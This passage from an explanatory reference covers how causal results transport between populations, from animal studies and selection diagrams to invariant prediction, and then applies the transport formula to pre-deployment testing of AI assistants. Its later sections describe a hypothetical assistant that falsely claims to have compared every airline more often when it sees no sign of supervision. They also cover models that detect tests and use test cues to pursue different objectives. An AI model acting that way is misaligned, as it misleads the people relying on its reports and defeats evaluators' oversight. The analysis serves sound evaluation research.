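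Steel's way out is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare it with the human one only at the stages where an important difference is likely. One of his examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, so the two animals give opposite predictions for humans. The comparison runs roughly as follows:

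1. In rats, liver enzymes turn the poison into a reactive substance, which binds to DNA and damages it. The damage can lead to cancer.
2. Mice produce the reactive substance too, but another enzyme quickly makes it harmless, so much less of it reaches their DNA.
3. Researchers therefore look at this stage in humans, using liver tissue and people who have already eaten contaminated food. Human livers lack the mouse's strong defence.
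4. In this respect humans resemble rats, so the result in rats is the better guide.

Researchers don't have to compare every step, because any important earlier difference between humans and rats should show up later as more or less damage to DNA. A few measurements late in the process can therefore replace many earlier ones. But they would miss a difference that arises after them, such as in how well cells repair the damage, or a separate route to cancer that bypasses this stage.

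Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that knowledge of mechanisms is usually good enough to justify extrapolating results. It is often incomplete, it may not hold outside the laboratory where scientists gained it, and mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Cardiology has a well-known example of incomplete knowledge misleading doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. A large trial then showed that some of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but made patients more likely to die.

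These are good reasons for caution, but not for ignoring mechanisms, because anyone who ignores them still has to assume something about how the target compares with the study. A more serious limitation for policy is that tracing a process tends to show whether an effect is likely more than how large it will be. Planners in Bangladesh might have learned this way that lessons for mothers would achieve little, but it would have been less help to an electricity supplier deciding whether the savings from Opower's reports would cover their cost.

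Some philosophers think the circle is less of a problem than Steel supposed. *External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?* distinguishes predicting what will happen in the target from explaining it, and argues that Steel's demand to break the circle is misplaced for predictions. Some of these predictions are deductive, meaning they must be true if their premises are. Selection diagrams express such premises by marking the mechanisms that may differ between two populations. But checking whether the premises are true still requires information about the target.

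### Should researchers stop asking about external validity?

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, found that researchers often discuss external validity in general terms but rarely analyse it in their own studies. They divide it into four dimensions, which make the question more manageable. For smaller classes, the questions might be these:

| Dimension | What a school district might ask |
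|---|---|
| Populations | Are our pupils older than those in the trial, or more often new to English? |
| Treatments | Would we reduce classes by as many pupils, and for as many years? |
| Outcomes | The trial measured test scores. Do we care more about how many pupils finish school? |
| Contexts | Can we find enough teachers and classrooms? |

Differences in context are often the hardest to account for. A trial usually includes several kinds of pupil, so researchers can check whether the effect differs among them. But if every school in the trial had enough teachers, researchers can't tell from the data what happens during a shortage.

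The philosopher Francesco Guala called the problem of extrapolation "a minor scandal" in the philosophy of science. In *Against External Validity*, Reiss (2017) agrees that there is a scandal but blames the concept of external validity, which he thinks encourages poor reasoning about evidence. People who use the concept start with a study and ask how far its result extends. Reiss wants them to reason directly about the target, relying on the concept as little as possible.

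An official in Bangladesh who worked this way would start by asking what would reduce malnutrition in these villages. The official might look at what children eat, who decides it, what food costs and how earlier local projects turned out. The success in Tamil Nadu would be one piece of evidence among many, and perhaps a minor one. This official would have been much more likely to learn about the role of mothers-in-law.

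Reiss's advice seems a sound way to organise an inquiry, and it is partly similar to Deaton and Cartwright's complaint that people demand external validity from trials that can't provide it. But the original question remains. If the official gives the Tamil Nadu result any weight, there must be some reason to think it bears on Bangladesh, and a colleague could fairly ask what that reason is.

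## When does causal theory allow a result to be carried to a new population?

An official who treats the Tamil Nadu project as any evidence about Bangladesh must believe that something works the same way in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim developed a way to draw such beliefs as a diagram and work out whether they justify applying the result to the new population. In their standard problem, researchers have run an experiment in one population, the source, but can only observe the other, the target.

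In one of their examples, officials want to use the results of a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles to predict its effect in New York. Some New Yorkers already take the treatment, but they chose to, and they may differ from those who didn't, so comparing the two groups could mislead. The effect is transportable if the trial results, the observations from New York and the stated assumptions together determine the treatment's effect in New York.

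### What a selection diagram asserts

A selection diagram is a causal diagram that both populations share, with extra nodes labelled S. An arrow from S to a variable marks a mechanism that may differ between the populations. If New Yorkers may be older than people in Los Angeles, part of the diagram is

S → age → outcome ← treatment

There is also an arrow from age to treatment, because older people seek treatment more often when nobody assigns it.

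The arrow from S to age is a cautious assumption, since it allows the ages to differ without requiring them to. Leaving out an arrow from S to the outcome means assuming something much stronger, that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. Anyone who suspects that New York's hospitals give the treatment less skilfully has to add that arrow. An unnecessary S node may stop researchers from using a valid result, but a missing one can lead them to a wrong answer. If every variable has an S node, the two cities have no known mechanism in common and the trial is no help.

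Researchers can ignore differences in how eager people are to take the treatment. New Yorkers may be more eager, for example, which would put an S node on the treatment itself. But the trial assigned treatment at random, so its result doesn't depend on who would have chosen it.

### Reweighting by age

A set of variables Z is *s-admissible* if, once researchers have set the treatment X and know the values of Z, learning which population S a person belongs to gives no further information about the outcome Y. Formally, Y is independent of S given X and Z in the diagram with the arrows into X removed.

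Researchers can check this by tracing every path between S and the outcome, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Knowing a variable usually blocks the paths that run through it. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, which blocks the path until the variable is known. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once someone knows that at least one came up tails, learning that the first was heads shows that the second was tails.

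Here the only path from S to the outcome runs through age, and knowing a person's age blocks it, so age is s-admissible. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) derives the transport formula from this in a few lines. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles, P* for probabilities in New York, and z for an age group.

1. In any population, the overall result is an average over age groups: P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)).
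2. Because age is s-admissible, the result within each age group is the same in both cities, so P(y | do(x), z) can replace P*(y | do(x), z).
3. Treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so P*(z | do(x)) is just P*(z), the group's share of New York's population.

The result is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The trial gives the treatment's effect in each age group, and a census gives each group's share of the population. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 among the young and by 0.3 among the old. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are old, the average effect there is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16. If 60% of New Yorkers are old, the average effect in New York is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22.

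Demographers have made this kind of adjustment for more than a century, and causal theory explains when it is correct. The adjustment also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case in the new setting also occurred in the tests. If the Los Angeles trial enrolled nobody over 80, the formula has no estimate of the effect on people over 80, and a census can't provide one.

### When the differing variable is not age

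Now suppose that both studies recorded language skill instead of age. Skill tends to increase with age but has no influence on the treatment or the outcome, and it is more common among New Yorkers. Pearl and Bareinboim show that replacing age with skill in the formula can be a mistake.

Suppose that of 100 people in Los Angeles, 70 are young and 30 are old, with the same effects as before. All the old people and 10 of the young ones are skilled. The average effect is then 0.25 among the 40 skilled people and 0.1 among the other 60. In New York, 80 of every 100 people are skilled, so reweighting by skill gives an average effect of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22.

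Whether this is right depends on why New Yorkers are more skilled. Perhaps the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply learn earlier. The S node then points to skill, and the correct formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)).

The effect in New York is still 0.16, so the reweighting has introduced an error. The skilled group there contains many more young people, so its average effect is 0.175 rather than 0.25. If skill instead depends on age in the same way in both cities, about 77% of New Yorkers must be old, and the true effect is about 0.25, which is higher than even the reweighted figure.

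A survey that finds that 80% of New Yorkers are skilled is consistent with both explanations. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is causal, not statistical, because the right formula for carrying a result over depends on which mechanism produced the difference between the populations.

The formula changes again if Z is a result of the treatment. Suppose a drug prevents heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol, and New Yorkers' cholesterol may respond to it differently. The S node then points to cholesterol, and the formula is

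P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x).

The weights are now the proportions of people with low and high cholesterol among New Yorkers *who take the drug*. If, in the trial, 5% of treated people with low cholesterol and 15% of those with high cholesterol developed heart disease, and half of the New Yorkers who take the drug have low cholesterol, the predicted rate under treatment is 10%. If only 20% of all New Yorkers have low cholesterol, using that figure instead would give a prediction of 13%.

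This formula assumes that no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol. If health-conscious people are more likely to take the drug and also eat better, their lower cholesterol will make it look more effective than it is. A second experiment in New York could then measure how the drug changes cholesterol there. That experiment might still cost less than a full trial, because researchers wouldn't have to wait for anyone to develop heart disease.

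### When no formula exists

A further hidden factor can make transport impossible. Suppose an unrecorded gene affects both cholesterol and heart disease, while other hidden factors affect both heart disease and who takes the drug. Arrows from S and from the gene now meet at cholesterol, so knowing a person's cholesterol opens a path between S and the gene. New Yorkers with low cholesterol may tend to differ in this gene from people in Los Angeles with the same level, and the trial's results within each cholesterol group no longer apply. Bareinboim and Pearl give a diagram with this kind of hidden cause as a case where no number of samples would help.

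The smallest case has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden cause of both and an S node pointing to the outcome. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves that no formula exists for this case by using two models that agree on all the available data. A story about two towns could illustrate the proof.

In the first town, half the people have a condition that calls for a drug. They take it, the others don't, and everyone is healthy. When a trial assigns the drug at random, half the participants get the wrong option and become ill. In the second town, the people with the condition also take the drug and the others don't, but everyone is ill. We want to know what would happen in the second town if everyone took the drug.

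- *Model 1.* The drug works in reverse in the second town, so it harms people with the condition and protects the others. Half the town would be ill.
- *Model 2.* Something in the second town makes everyone ill whatever they take. The whole town would be ill.

Both models predict exactly the same trial results in the first town and the same observations in both towns. No calculation from these data could give the right answer under both models, even if the trial in the first town were larger.

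Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that decides, for any selection diagram, whether a result can be carried to the target population. It splits the target quantity into factors and tries to obtain each one from the source experiment or from observations of the target. It returns a formula if it succeeds, and otherwise the part of the diagram that made it fail. They prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning it fails only when no formula exists.

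This strong result also helps researchers plan, because a formula shows which variables they need to measure and which they can skip. With several sources, different factors in the formula may come from different sources. In an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), one source has an altered mechanism for a variable C, but its data are still usable because the experimenters there set C themselves, which overrides the altered mechanism.

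When the algorithm fails, extra knowledge, such as that a drug never harms anyone, can still make transport possible, because the algorithm makes no assumptions about the form of the mechanisms. Researchers can also settle for a range of values. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) computes intervals for cases with no formula or no data from the target. The user has to specify how far the mechanisms may shift. In the paper's experiments, the intervals contained the true value when the allowed shift was as large as the real one.

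### Where the diagram comes from

The completeness result takes the diagram as given. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing it requires more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram, because the researcher must judge how two populations differ as well as how one of them works. Data can contradict a diagram, but as the language example shows, the data aren't always enough to decide between two diagrams that require different formulas.

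*Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require detailed knowledge of the causal diagram. It compares the outcomes of a trial in the source population with those of people in the target population who chose the same treatment. If the outcomes match within every group defined by some set of variables, that is evidence that the set is s-admissible and also accounts for who chose treatment. But they could also match because two biases cancel out, so the method has to assume that this doesn't happen. That general assumption may be easier to defend than a detailed diagram in a hospital with hundreds of recorded variables. However, the method finds no such set in some cases where a researcher who knew the diagram could have transported the result.

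Statisticians who don't draw causal diagrams state a similar assumption differently. According to *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025), transporting a trial's result requires that, among people with the same measured characteristics, taking part in the trial is unrelated to how they would respond. No test can establish this, but researchers can estimate how wrong they might be. In one example, the estimated benefit in the target population was 10 percentage points, and an unmeasured difference about as strong as the measured ones would put it between roughly 7 and 13. The treatment would still look worthwhile in that range, though the calculation can't rule out a larger unmeasured difference.

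### Russian roulette in two cities

Anders Huitfeldt, in *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019), argued that researchers should think more closely about how effects differ between groups and how this relates to the scale used to measure them. An effect can be constant on one scale and not on another. A drug that halves everyone's risk of death has the same relative effect everywhere, but it prevents 10 deaths per 100 people where the risk is 20% and only one where it is 2%. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) argues that an effect measure may average neatly across groups within a population and still fail to carry over to another.

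Huitfeldt and his co-authors doubted that selection diagrams were much help with such questions. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, replied using Huitfeldt's example, an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. In Los Angeles, 17.5% of those assigned to play die during the trial, compared with 1% of the others. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. The problem is to predict how many would die in New York if everyone there had to play.

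Death rates differ between the cities, so the simplest selection diagram has an S node pointing to death, and the effect in New York can't be derived from it. Yet most people would feel able to work out the effect, because Russian roulette kills by chance and a revolver with six chambers presumably works the same way in New York.

Cinelli and Pearl put this knowledge into the diagram by separating bad luck in the game from all other causes of death. The S node now points only to the other causes. They also specify that a person dies if either cause strikes, and that the two are independent. From the Los Angeles figures, the chance that the game kills someone who would otherwise have survived is

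(0.175 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 1/6.

In New York, 5% would die anyway and the game would kill a sixth of the remaining 95%, for a total of 20.8%. Adding the 16.5-point difference from Los Angeles to New York's 5% would have given 21.5%, and multiplying that 5% by the Los Angeles ratio of 17.5 would have given 87.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the game never saves anyone. Without that assumption, and with everything else unchanged, Cinelli and Pearl's bounds put the New York figure between 16.8% and 20.8%.

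In a forum post with the same title, Cinelli, writing as carlos_cinelli, says that Huitfeldt's results follow once the diagram includes these constraints. That seems right, but Huitfeldt had identified a sound inference that the simple diagram rules out, and that inference depends mostly on the extra knowledge. Everyone knows how a revolver kills, but researchers often don't know whether a new drug acts independently of a patient's other risks. When they don't, choosing a scale means guessing at the mechanism. Cinelli and Pearl point out that even revolvers might differ between populations, since New York's might have a different number of chambers.

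### Predictions that stay stable

Machine-learning researchers have used the same ideas to build predictors that keep working when some mechanisms change. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) starts from a selection diagram that marks the unstable mechanisms. Its method predicts from the distribution that would result if someone intervened to set the unstable variables, and needs no data from the new setting.

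In Cheryl's case, the forecaster records whether she eats bananas but not her potassium, and knows that her reason for eating bananas may change. Since bananas don't cause her migraines, the stable forecast does not use them and always predicts "no migraine". It is right on 74% of days, whether or not her colleague brings bananas. That is eight percentage points worse than the banana rule if nothing changes, but far better once her colleague starts bringing bananas.

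Researchers often have no diagram but do have data from several environments. *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) introduced a method for this case, called invariant causal prediction. It tests each set of possible predictors to see whether the outcome depends on that set in the same way in every environment, then keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

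Suppose Cheryl has blood tests during two periods, and she has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days in the first and 50% in the second. After a banana, her chance of a migraine is 65% in the first period and 82% in the second, so bananas alone fail the test. In both periods, her chance is 90% with a deficiency and 10% without one. The sets that pass are potassium alone and potassium with bananas, so the method keeps potassium, which is in both sets and is the true cause. The banana rule scores the same in both periods, so comparing scores would have missed the dependence that this test reveals.

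At a chosen level of confidence, the method guarantees that every predictor it keeps is a direct cause. But the guarantee requires that no environment changes the mechanism that produces the outcome and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable affects both the predictors and the outcome. The environments also have to differ in ways that help separate causes from other predictors. If Cheryl had been deficient on 20% of days in both periods, bananas would have passed too.

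For images, nobody can list the candidate causes, since a single pixel doesn't cause much. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a network to find features for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. In their best-known experiment, a network had to sort coloured handwritten digits into low and high. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. The digit's shape gave the right label 75% of the time in all three. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and got 17% right in the test, while one trained with the new method got about 67%.

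Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski later proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that the method can fail even in a simple linear setting unless there are more training environments than unstable features. They also showed that, in more complex settings, a predictor can nearly satisfy the method's requirement in training and still rely on the unstable features in situations different enough from training. Kamath and colleagues (2021) found that the practical version can do worse than ordinary training even on simple problems much like the coloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared many such methods on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of them.

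Invariance across the training environments is therefore better evidence than a steady score, but it is still evidence only about those environments. To extend it to new environments, we need a reason to think that the mechanisms that may change there also varied in training.

### Populations with different variables

Selection diagrams assume that the same variables describe both populations, but the available records often differ. One hospital may report pain on a ten-point scale and another as mild, moderate or severe, and each may run blood tests that the other doesn't. *Improving RCT-Based Treatment Effect Estimation Under Covariate Mismatch via Calibrated Alignment* (2026) combines a small trial with a large observational study that shares only some of its variables. This improves estimates for the trial's own population, so it doesn't by itself carry the result to a new one.

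*Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites* (2025) tries to predict how treated patients would do at a target site that has data only on untreated patients. The source site has data on both groups. The method learns a transformation that turns the source's untreated group into the target's, even if the two sites record different variables or report outcomes differently, and then applies it to the source's treated group. This works only if the same transformation holds for treated patients. If the treatment works differently at the target site, the data on its untreated patients may not show that.

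## Which causal assumptions would let good behaviour carry over?

A company that tests an AI assistant before deployment is in much the same position as the researchers who ran a trial in Los Angeles and wanted to predict the effect in New York. The tests are its source population and deployment is its target. Medical statisticians already transport results about a model's errors this way. Voter, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models*, derive a formula that uses a prediction model's errors among patients in a trial to estimate how large its errors would be among patients outside it. A similar formula covers conduct, meaning whether a system acts well and not only whether it answers correctly. The derivation below is this reference's own, although each step is standard.

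### The transport formula for conduct

Let x be everything the model sees in a case, including its instructions, the user's messages, tool results and any notes from earlier conversations. Let a be the action it takes, and let g mean that the action is good. P stands for probabilities in the tests and P* for probabilities in deployment.

1. In any setting, the rate of good behaviour is an average over everything the model might see and do: P*(g) = Σ_{x,a} P*(g | x, a) P*(a | x) P*(x).
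2. If the model's weights are frozen, it chooses among its actions with the same probabilities whenever it sees the same x. P(a | x) can therefore replace P*(a | x).

The result is

P*(g) = Σ_{x,a} P*(g | x, a) P(a | x) P*(x).

(A task with many steps needs a longer version with factors for each step, because the model's earlier actions affect what it sees later.)

The corresponding selection diagram is

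S → x → a → g

with another arrow from x to g, because whether an action is good depends on the situation. No arrow runs from S to a. Researchers who study people rarely have this advantage, since two people may respond differently to the same offer, whereas two copies of a model have identical weights.

Having the same P(a | x) everywhere does not guarantee good behaviour, because testers have observed it only for the inputs they tried. Assistant B, which buys the first suitable flight on the list, kept following the same policy when the booking site started selling its top position and the lists changed.

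Similar formulas appear in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) studies this problem when the new policy will also face a different mix of cases. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) uses the same three factors as the formula here: the mix of situations, the policy, and the reward for an action in a situation. In that paper, the reward factor stays fixed while the other two may change. With a frozen model, the policy stays fixed, and testers need six assumptions to argue for the rest.

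### Assumption 1: the same model, tools and memory

Even when an assistant's weights are frozen, its actions also depend on its tools, its safety filters and the settings that control how randomly it picks its words. In medicine, the matching requirement is that a treatment has no hidden versions. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology. A company fails to meet it if it tests one version of an assistant and releases another.

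Memory is a common reason this assumption fails. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 users and found that such context often made models more sycophantic, or too ready to agree. Memory profiles, which summarise what a model knows about its user, led to the largest increases, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests three popular memory systems, which save snippets of old conversations and insert them into new ones, and also finds that they may increase sycophancy. Tests that start every conversation without earlier context would miss these increases.

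Remembered notes can be counted as part of x, so that the system is the same and only its inputs differ, but this reclassifies the problem without removing it. The tests then lacked a kind of input that is common in deployment, so the problem falls under the overlap assumption below.

### Assumption 2: the same consequences and the same standard

The same action in response to the same input must be equally good in both settings, so that P*(g | x, a) = P(g | x, a). This assumption can fail even if the model acts exactly as it did in the tests. Deleting a folder does no harm in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, but the same command may destroy somebody's work in real use.

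*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives a less obvious example. The researchers put questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. This judge rated every answer once with no information about the user, and again with professionally written profiles of possible users. Without a profile, the answers typically scored 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The researchers acknowledge that the exact scores depend on the judge and its instructions, but the drop appeared for all three models and both subjects.

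In that experiment x and a stayed the same, and the answer became worse because of facts about the user that the model never saw. Adding details that users said they would disclose didn't fully close the gap. Voter and colleagues allow for the same problem in medicine, where a prediction tool may use only a few easy measurements but researchers may need many more to transport its error rate. Testers of an assistant may likewise have to record facts about users that the assistant never learns.

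What counts as good can also change with who is judging. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, consider cases where crowdworkers, who tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, rate a system whose users may be older. Their method corrects for the different mix of raters and for raters who skip sensitive material. It assumes raters with the same recorded characteristics would give the same content the same range of ratings in both settings.

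Even a proof can depend on the unstated assumption that an action is equally harmful in testing and in deployment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns the limit of √(2I) on changes in behaviour into a limit on harm, where I again measures how much a model's observations reveal about whether it is being tested. If the harm from an action lies between 0 and B, then by the theorem, average harm in tests and in deployment differs by at most B√(2I). But the paper lets harm depend on the setting as well as the action. Suppose a model always runs the same delete command and sees nothing that reveals where it is. I is then zero, so the theorem implies equal harm in both settings, yet the command could do no harm in the sandbox and the greatest possible harm outside it.

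### Assumption 3: overlap

Tests can't include every conversation that a chatbot will have in deployment, because almost all of them are unique. Testers therefore sort conversations into groups, for instance by language and topic, and require the tests to include every group that occurs in deployment.

They also need to know how common each group is in deployment. This is hard to establish in advance for a product that people can use for anything. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs doesn't justify treating it as a description of real use. Someone has to explain which users the tests represent and why.

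Some cases can't safely occur in a test. A company can give its assistant a pretend bank account, but if the assistant can tell the money isn't real, the tests still don't cover cases with real money. *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* discusses a similar difficulty with patients whom a trial's entry rules exclude. It recommends considering a narrower target population to avoid extrapolating too far. Similarly, a company could claim good conduct only for payments up to €500 and send larger ones to a human.

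### Assumption 4: the groups screen off the setting

Let z be the group that a case belongs to. Testers would like to use the simpler formula

P*(g) = Σ_z P(g | z) P*(z),

which works like reweighting by age. It is correct if good behaviour is equally common within each group in both settings. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, z has to be s-admissible.

Frozen weights don't guarantee that the rate of good behaviour within a group stays the same in deployment. They guarantee the same behaviour only for exactly the same x, and a group such as "requests in German about flights" contains many different x's. If deployment has a different mix of cases within the group, the rate may differ. Similarly, people in New York and Los Angeles with the same language skill responded differently to a treatment when they differed in age.

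Three kinds of detail are especially likely to cause trouble:

- *Test cues.* The requests in the tests may be unusually tidy, or mention a made-up company.
- *Stakes.* A false statement may gain the assistant little in a test and a great deal in deployment.
- *Available options.* An assistant that can only book flights in the tests may also be able to send emails once it is deployed.

A version of the first problem occurs in studies of people, where taking part can change how they behave. This is called the Hawthorne effect, and Voter and colleagues have to assume that it is absent. A language model can respond to test cues without having any plan. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes a model that depends on a cue because it learned a quirk of the test format from one that uses the cue to pursue different objectives in different settings. The two can look the same in the tests, and the simpler formula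 can give the wrong answer for both.

More detailed groups make the assumption more plausible, but they leave fewer tests in each group and none in some. Guerdan and colleagues deal with this in their experiments by compressing each text into a short list of numbers. They must then assume that the compression keeps everything that both affects the ratings and differs between the settings.

### Assumption 5: the tests include distinguishing ones

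If a rival goal would lead to bad behaviour in deployment, some of the tests must distinguish it from the intended goal. For the booking assistants, those tests must include lists with a sponsored flight at the top.

This assumption isn't fully independent of the others. If sponsored lists occur in deployment and the testers treat them as a separate group, the overlap assumption already requires the tests to include them. If the testers mix them in with ordinary lists, the groups fail to screen off the setting. If no site ever sells its top position, assistant B will keep buying the cheapest flight even if no one has run a distinguishing test. The assumption is still worth listing separately because testers can cover every language and length of trip without asking which other goals would produce the same results.

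Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies a similar idea for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Suppose an attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An attack that would succeed against 90% of both provides no evidence when it fails. Kaur calculates that one failure of the first attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary test prompts, when those answers are used to distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000.

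### Assumption 6: cases do not influence one another

Dependence between cases can make test results look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose an unsafe model would respond harmfully to 1% of a test's 520 prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. If the prompts are independent, Kaur's formula implies that seeing no harmful responses lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 14. But if the test consists of 26 prompts, each worded 20 ways, and the model treats all the wordings of a prompt alike, the same result counts as 26 trials and lowers the odds by only 12%. Kaur describes an extreme case in which a model detects that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for the whole evaluation. All the results then depend on that one choice, so adding more prompts may provide little new evidence.

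Cases can also affect one another in deployment. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same language model and chose between two opinions. At each step one agent saw what the others thought and stated its own view. Let m be the first opinion's lead over the second, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

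P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β is the pull of the majority and h is the model's own leaning.

With invented values of β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 6% of the time when nine in ten of them hold the second. A group that starts with this nine-to-one majority tends to stay trapped, with about 96% of its agents holding the opinion the model disfavours. De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs could produce such a trapped group for Gemma 3 27B, and 30% could for ChatGPT. They call these groups misaligned, but they mean only that a group holds the opposite view from the one it would reach from an even start. That view may or may not be harmful.

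Each agent in the group still follows the same P(a | x), because x includes the other agents' opinions. But the agents produce one another's inputs, so P*(x) depends partly on the model's own behaviour. A company therefore can't learn P*(x) by studying its customers, and testing agents one at a time may miss the inputs that matter.

### What accuracy needs, and what testers can check

Accuracy here means whether a model can get a task right. It depends on some of the same assumptions as good conduct, but often on weaker versions of them.

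| Assumption | Does accuracy need it? | Can testers check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same model, tools and memory | Yes | Mostly, by comparing versions and settings |
| 2. Same consequences and standard | In part: the right answers must stay the same | In part, by following up real cases |
| 3. Overlap | Yes, for features that affect difficulty | Yes, for features they record in both settings |
| 4. Groups screen off the setting | In part: other features must not affect skill | Not from tests alone, though results from deployment can refute it |
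| 5. Distinguishing tests | No | Only for rival goals that someone has thought of |
| 6. Cases do not influence one another | Yes | In part, by testing groups of agents |

The same split appears in medicine, where *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* notes that researchers can verify only some of the assumptions behind a transported result. Voter and colleagues say researchers cannot test whether the measured characteristics account for all the relevant differences between two populations. Assuming that they do corresponds to assuming that the groups screen off the setting. Researchers can examine overlap in the data, though Voter and colleagues warn that it can be hard to judge. Adamson and colleagues recommend assessing whether the assumptions are plausible before calculating anything, which would be sensible for AI testers too.

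AI testers also have an advantage over medical researchers, who can't give the same patient the same treatment twice under identical conditions. Once an assistant is in use, its developers can save the full input from a real case and run it through a copy of the frozen model as often as they like, so they don't need to group those cases with others. But replaying only works for cases that have already happened, and only if the copy gets exactly the same input as the original.

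### An assistant that notices supervision

Suppose the booking assistant also has to tell employees how it searched, and it sometimes claims to have compared every airline when it looked at only one. It does this less often when its instructions mention that the travel office will review the log.

| | Misconduct | Share of tests | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision visible | 0.1% | 98% | 40% |
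| Supervision not visible | 5% | 2% | 60% |
| *Overall misconduct* | | *0.2%* | *3.0%* |
| *Overall task success* | | *90%* | *90%* |

The misconduct rate in the tests is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.2%,

and in deployment it is

0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.0%.

Misconduct becomes about 15 times as common, although the assistant follows the same policy throughout. It finds the cheapest suitable flight 90% of the time in both settings, so anyone watching only the score would see no difference.

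Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.2% more precisely. Reweighting by the wrong feature wouldn't help either. If supervision is visible in 98% of short-trip tests and 98% of long-trip tests, misconduct is 0.2% in both groups, and any mix of them also gives 0.2%.

Testers who recorded whether supervision was visible could use the tests to predict the 3.0% rate of misconduct in deployment. Their estimate would be rough, because only 200 of the 10,000 tests would lack visible supervision, and the assistant would misreport its search in about 10 of those. The 95% confidence interval for the deployment rate would run from about 1.5% to 5.4%. Removing the notice from half of the tests would narrow the interval to between 2.7% and 3.4%.

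Now suppose they never tested the assistant without visible supervision, but know that 60% of real cases will be like that. The assistant might behave badly in all of these cases or in none. The rate of good conduct in deployment is therefore at least

0.4 × 99.9% + 0.6 × 0% = 40.0%

and at most

0.4 × 99.9% + 0.6 × 100% = 99.96%.

A million more supervised tests would leave this range almost unchanged, because its width is the share of cases that nobody tested. Santos-Grueiro's bound doesn't help much, because it allows the two rates to differ by up to 74 percentage points even if visible supervision is the only difference between the settings and misconduct is equally harmful in both.

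The same arithmetic gives a range of 36% to 96% for task success. Few people would take that range seriously, because there is good reason to think a notice about the travel office doesn't make flights harder to compare. There is no equally good reason to think the notice has no effect on honesty, so testers can often extend a result about accuracy to new cases on weaker evidence than they need for a result about conduct.

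### From behaviour to a goal

If all six assumptions hold, a company can work out how often its assistant will behave well in deployment, but not what the assistant's goal is. To infer the goal from behaviour, the company must also assume that one stable goal explains what the assistant does in both tested and untested cases.

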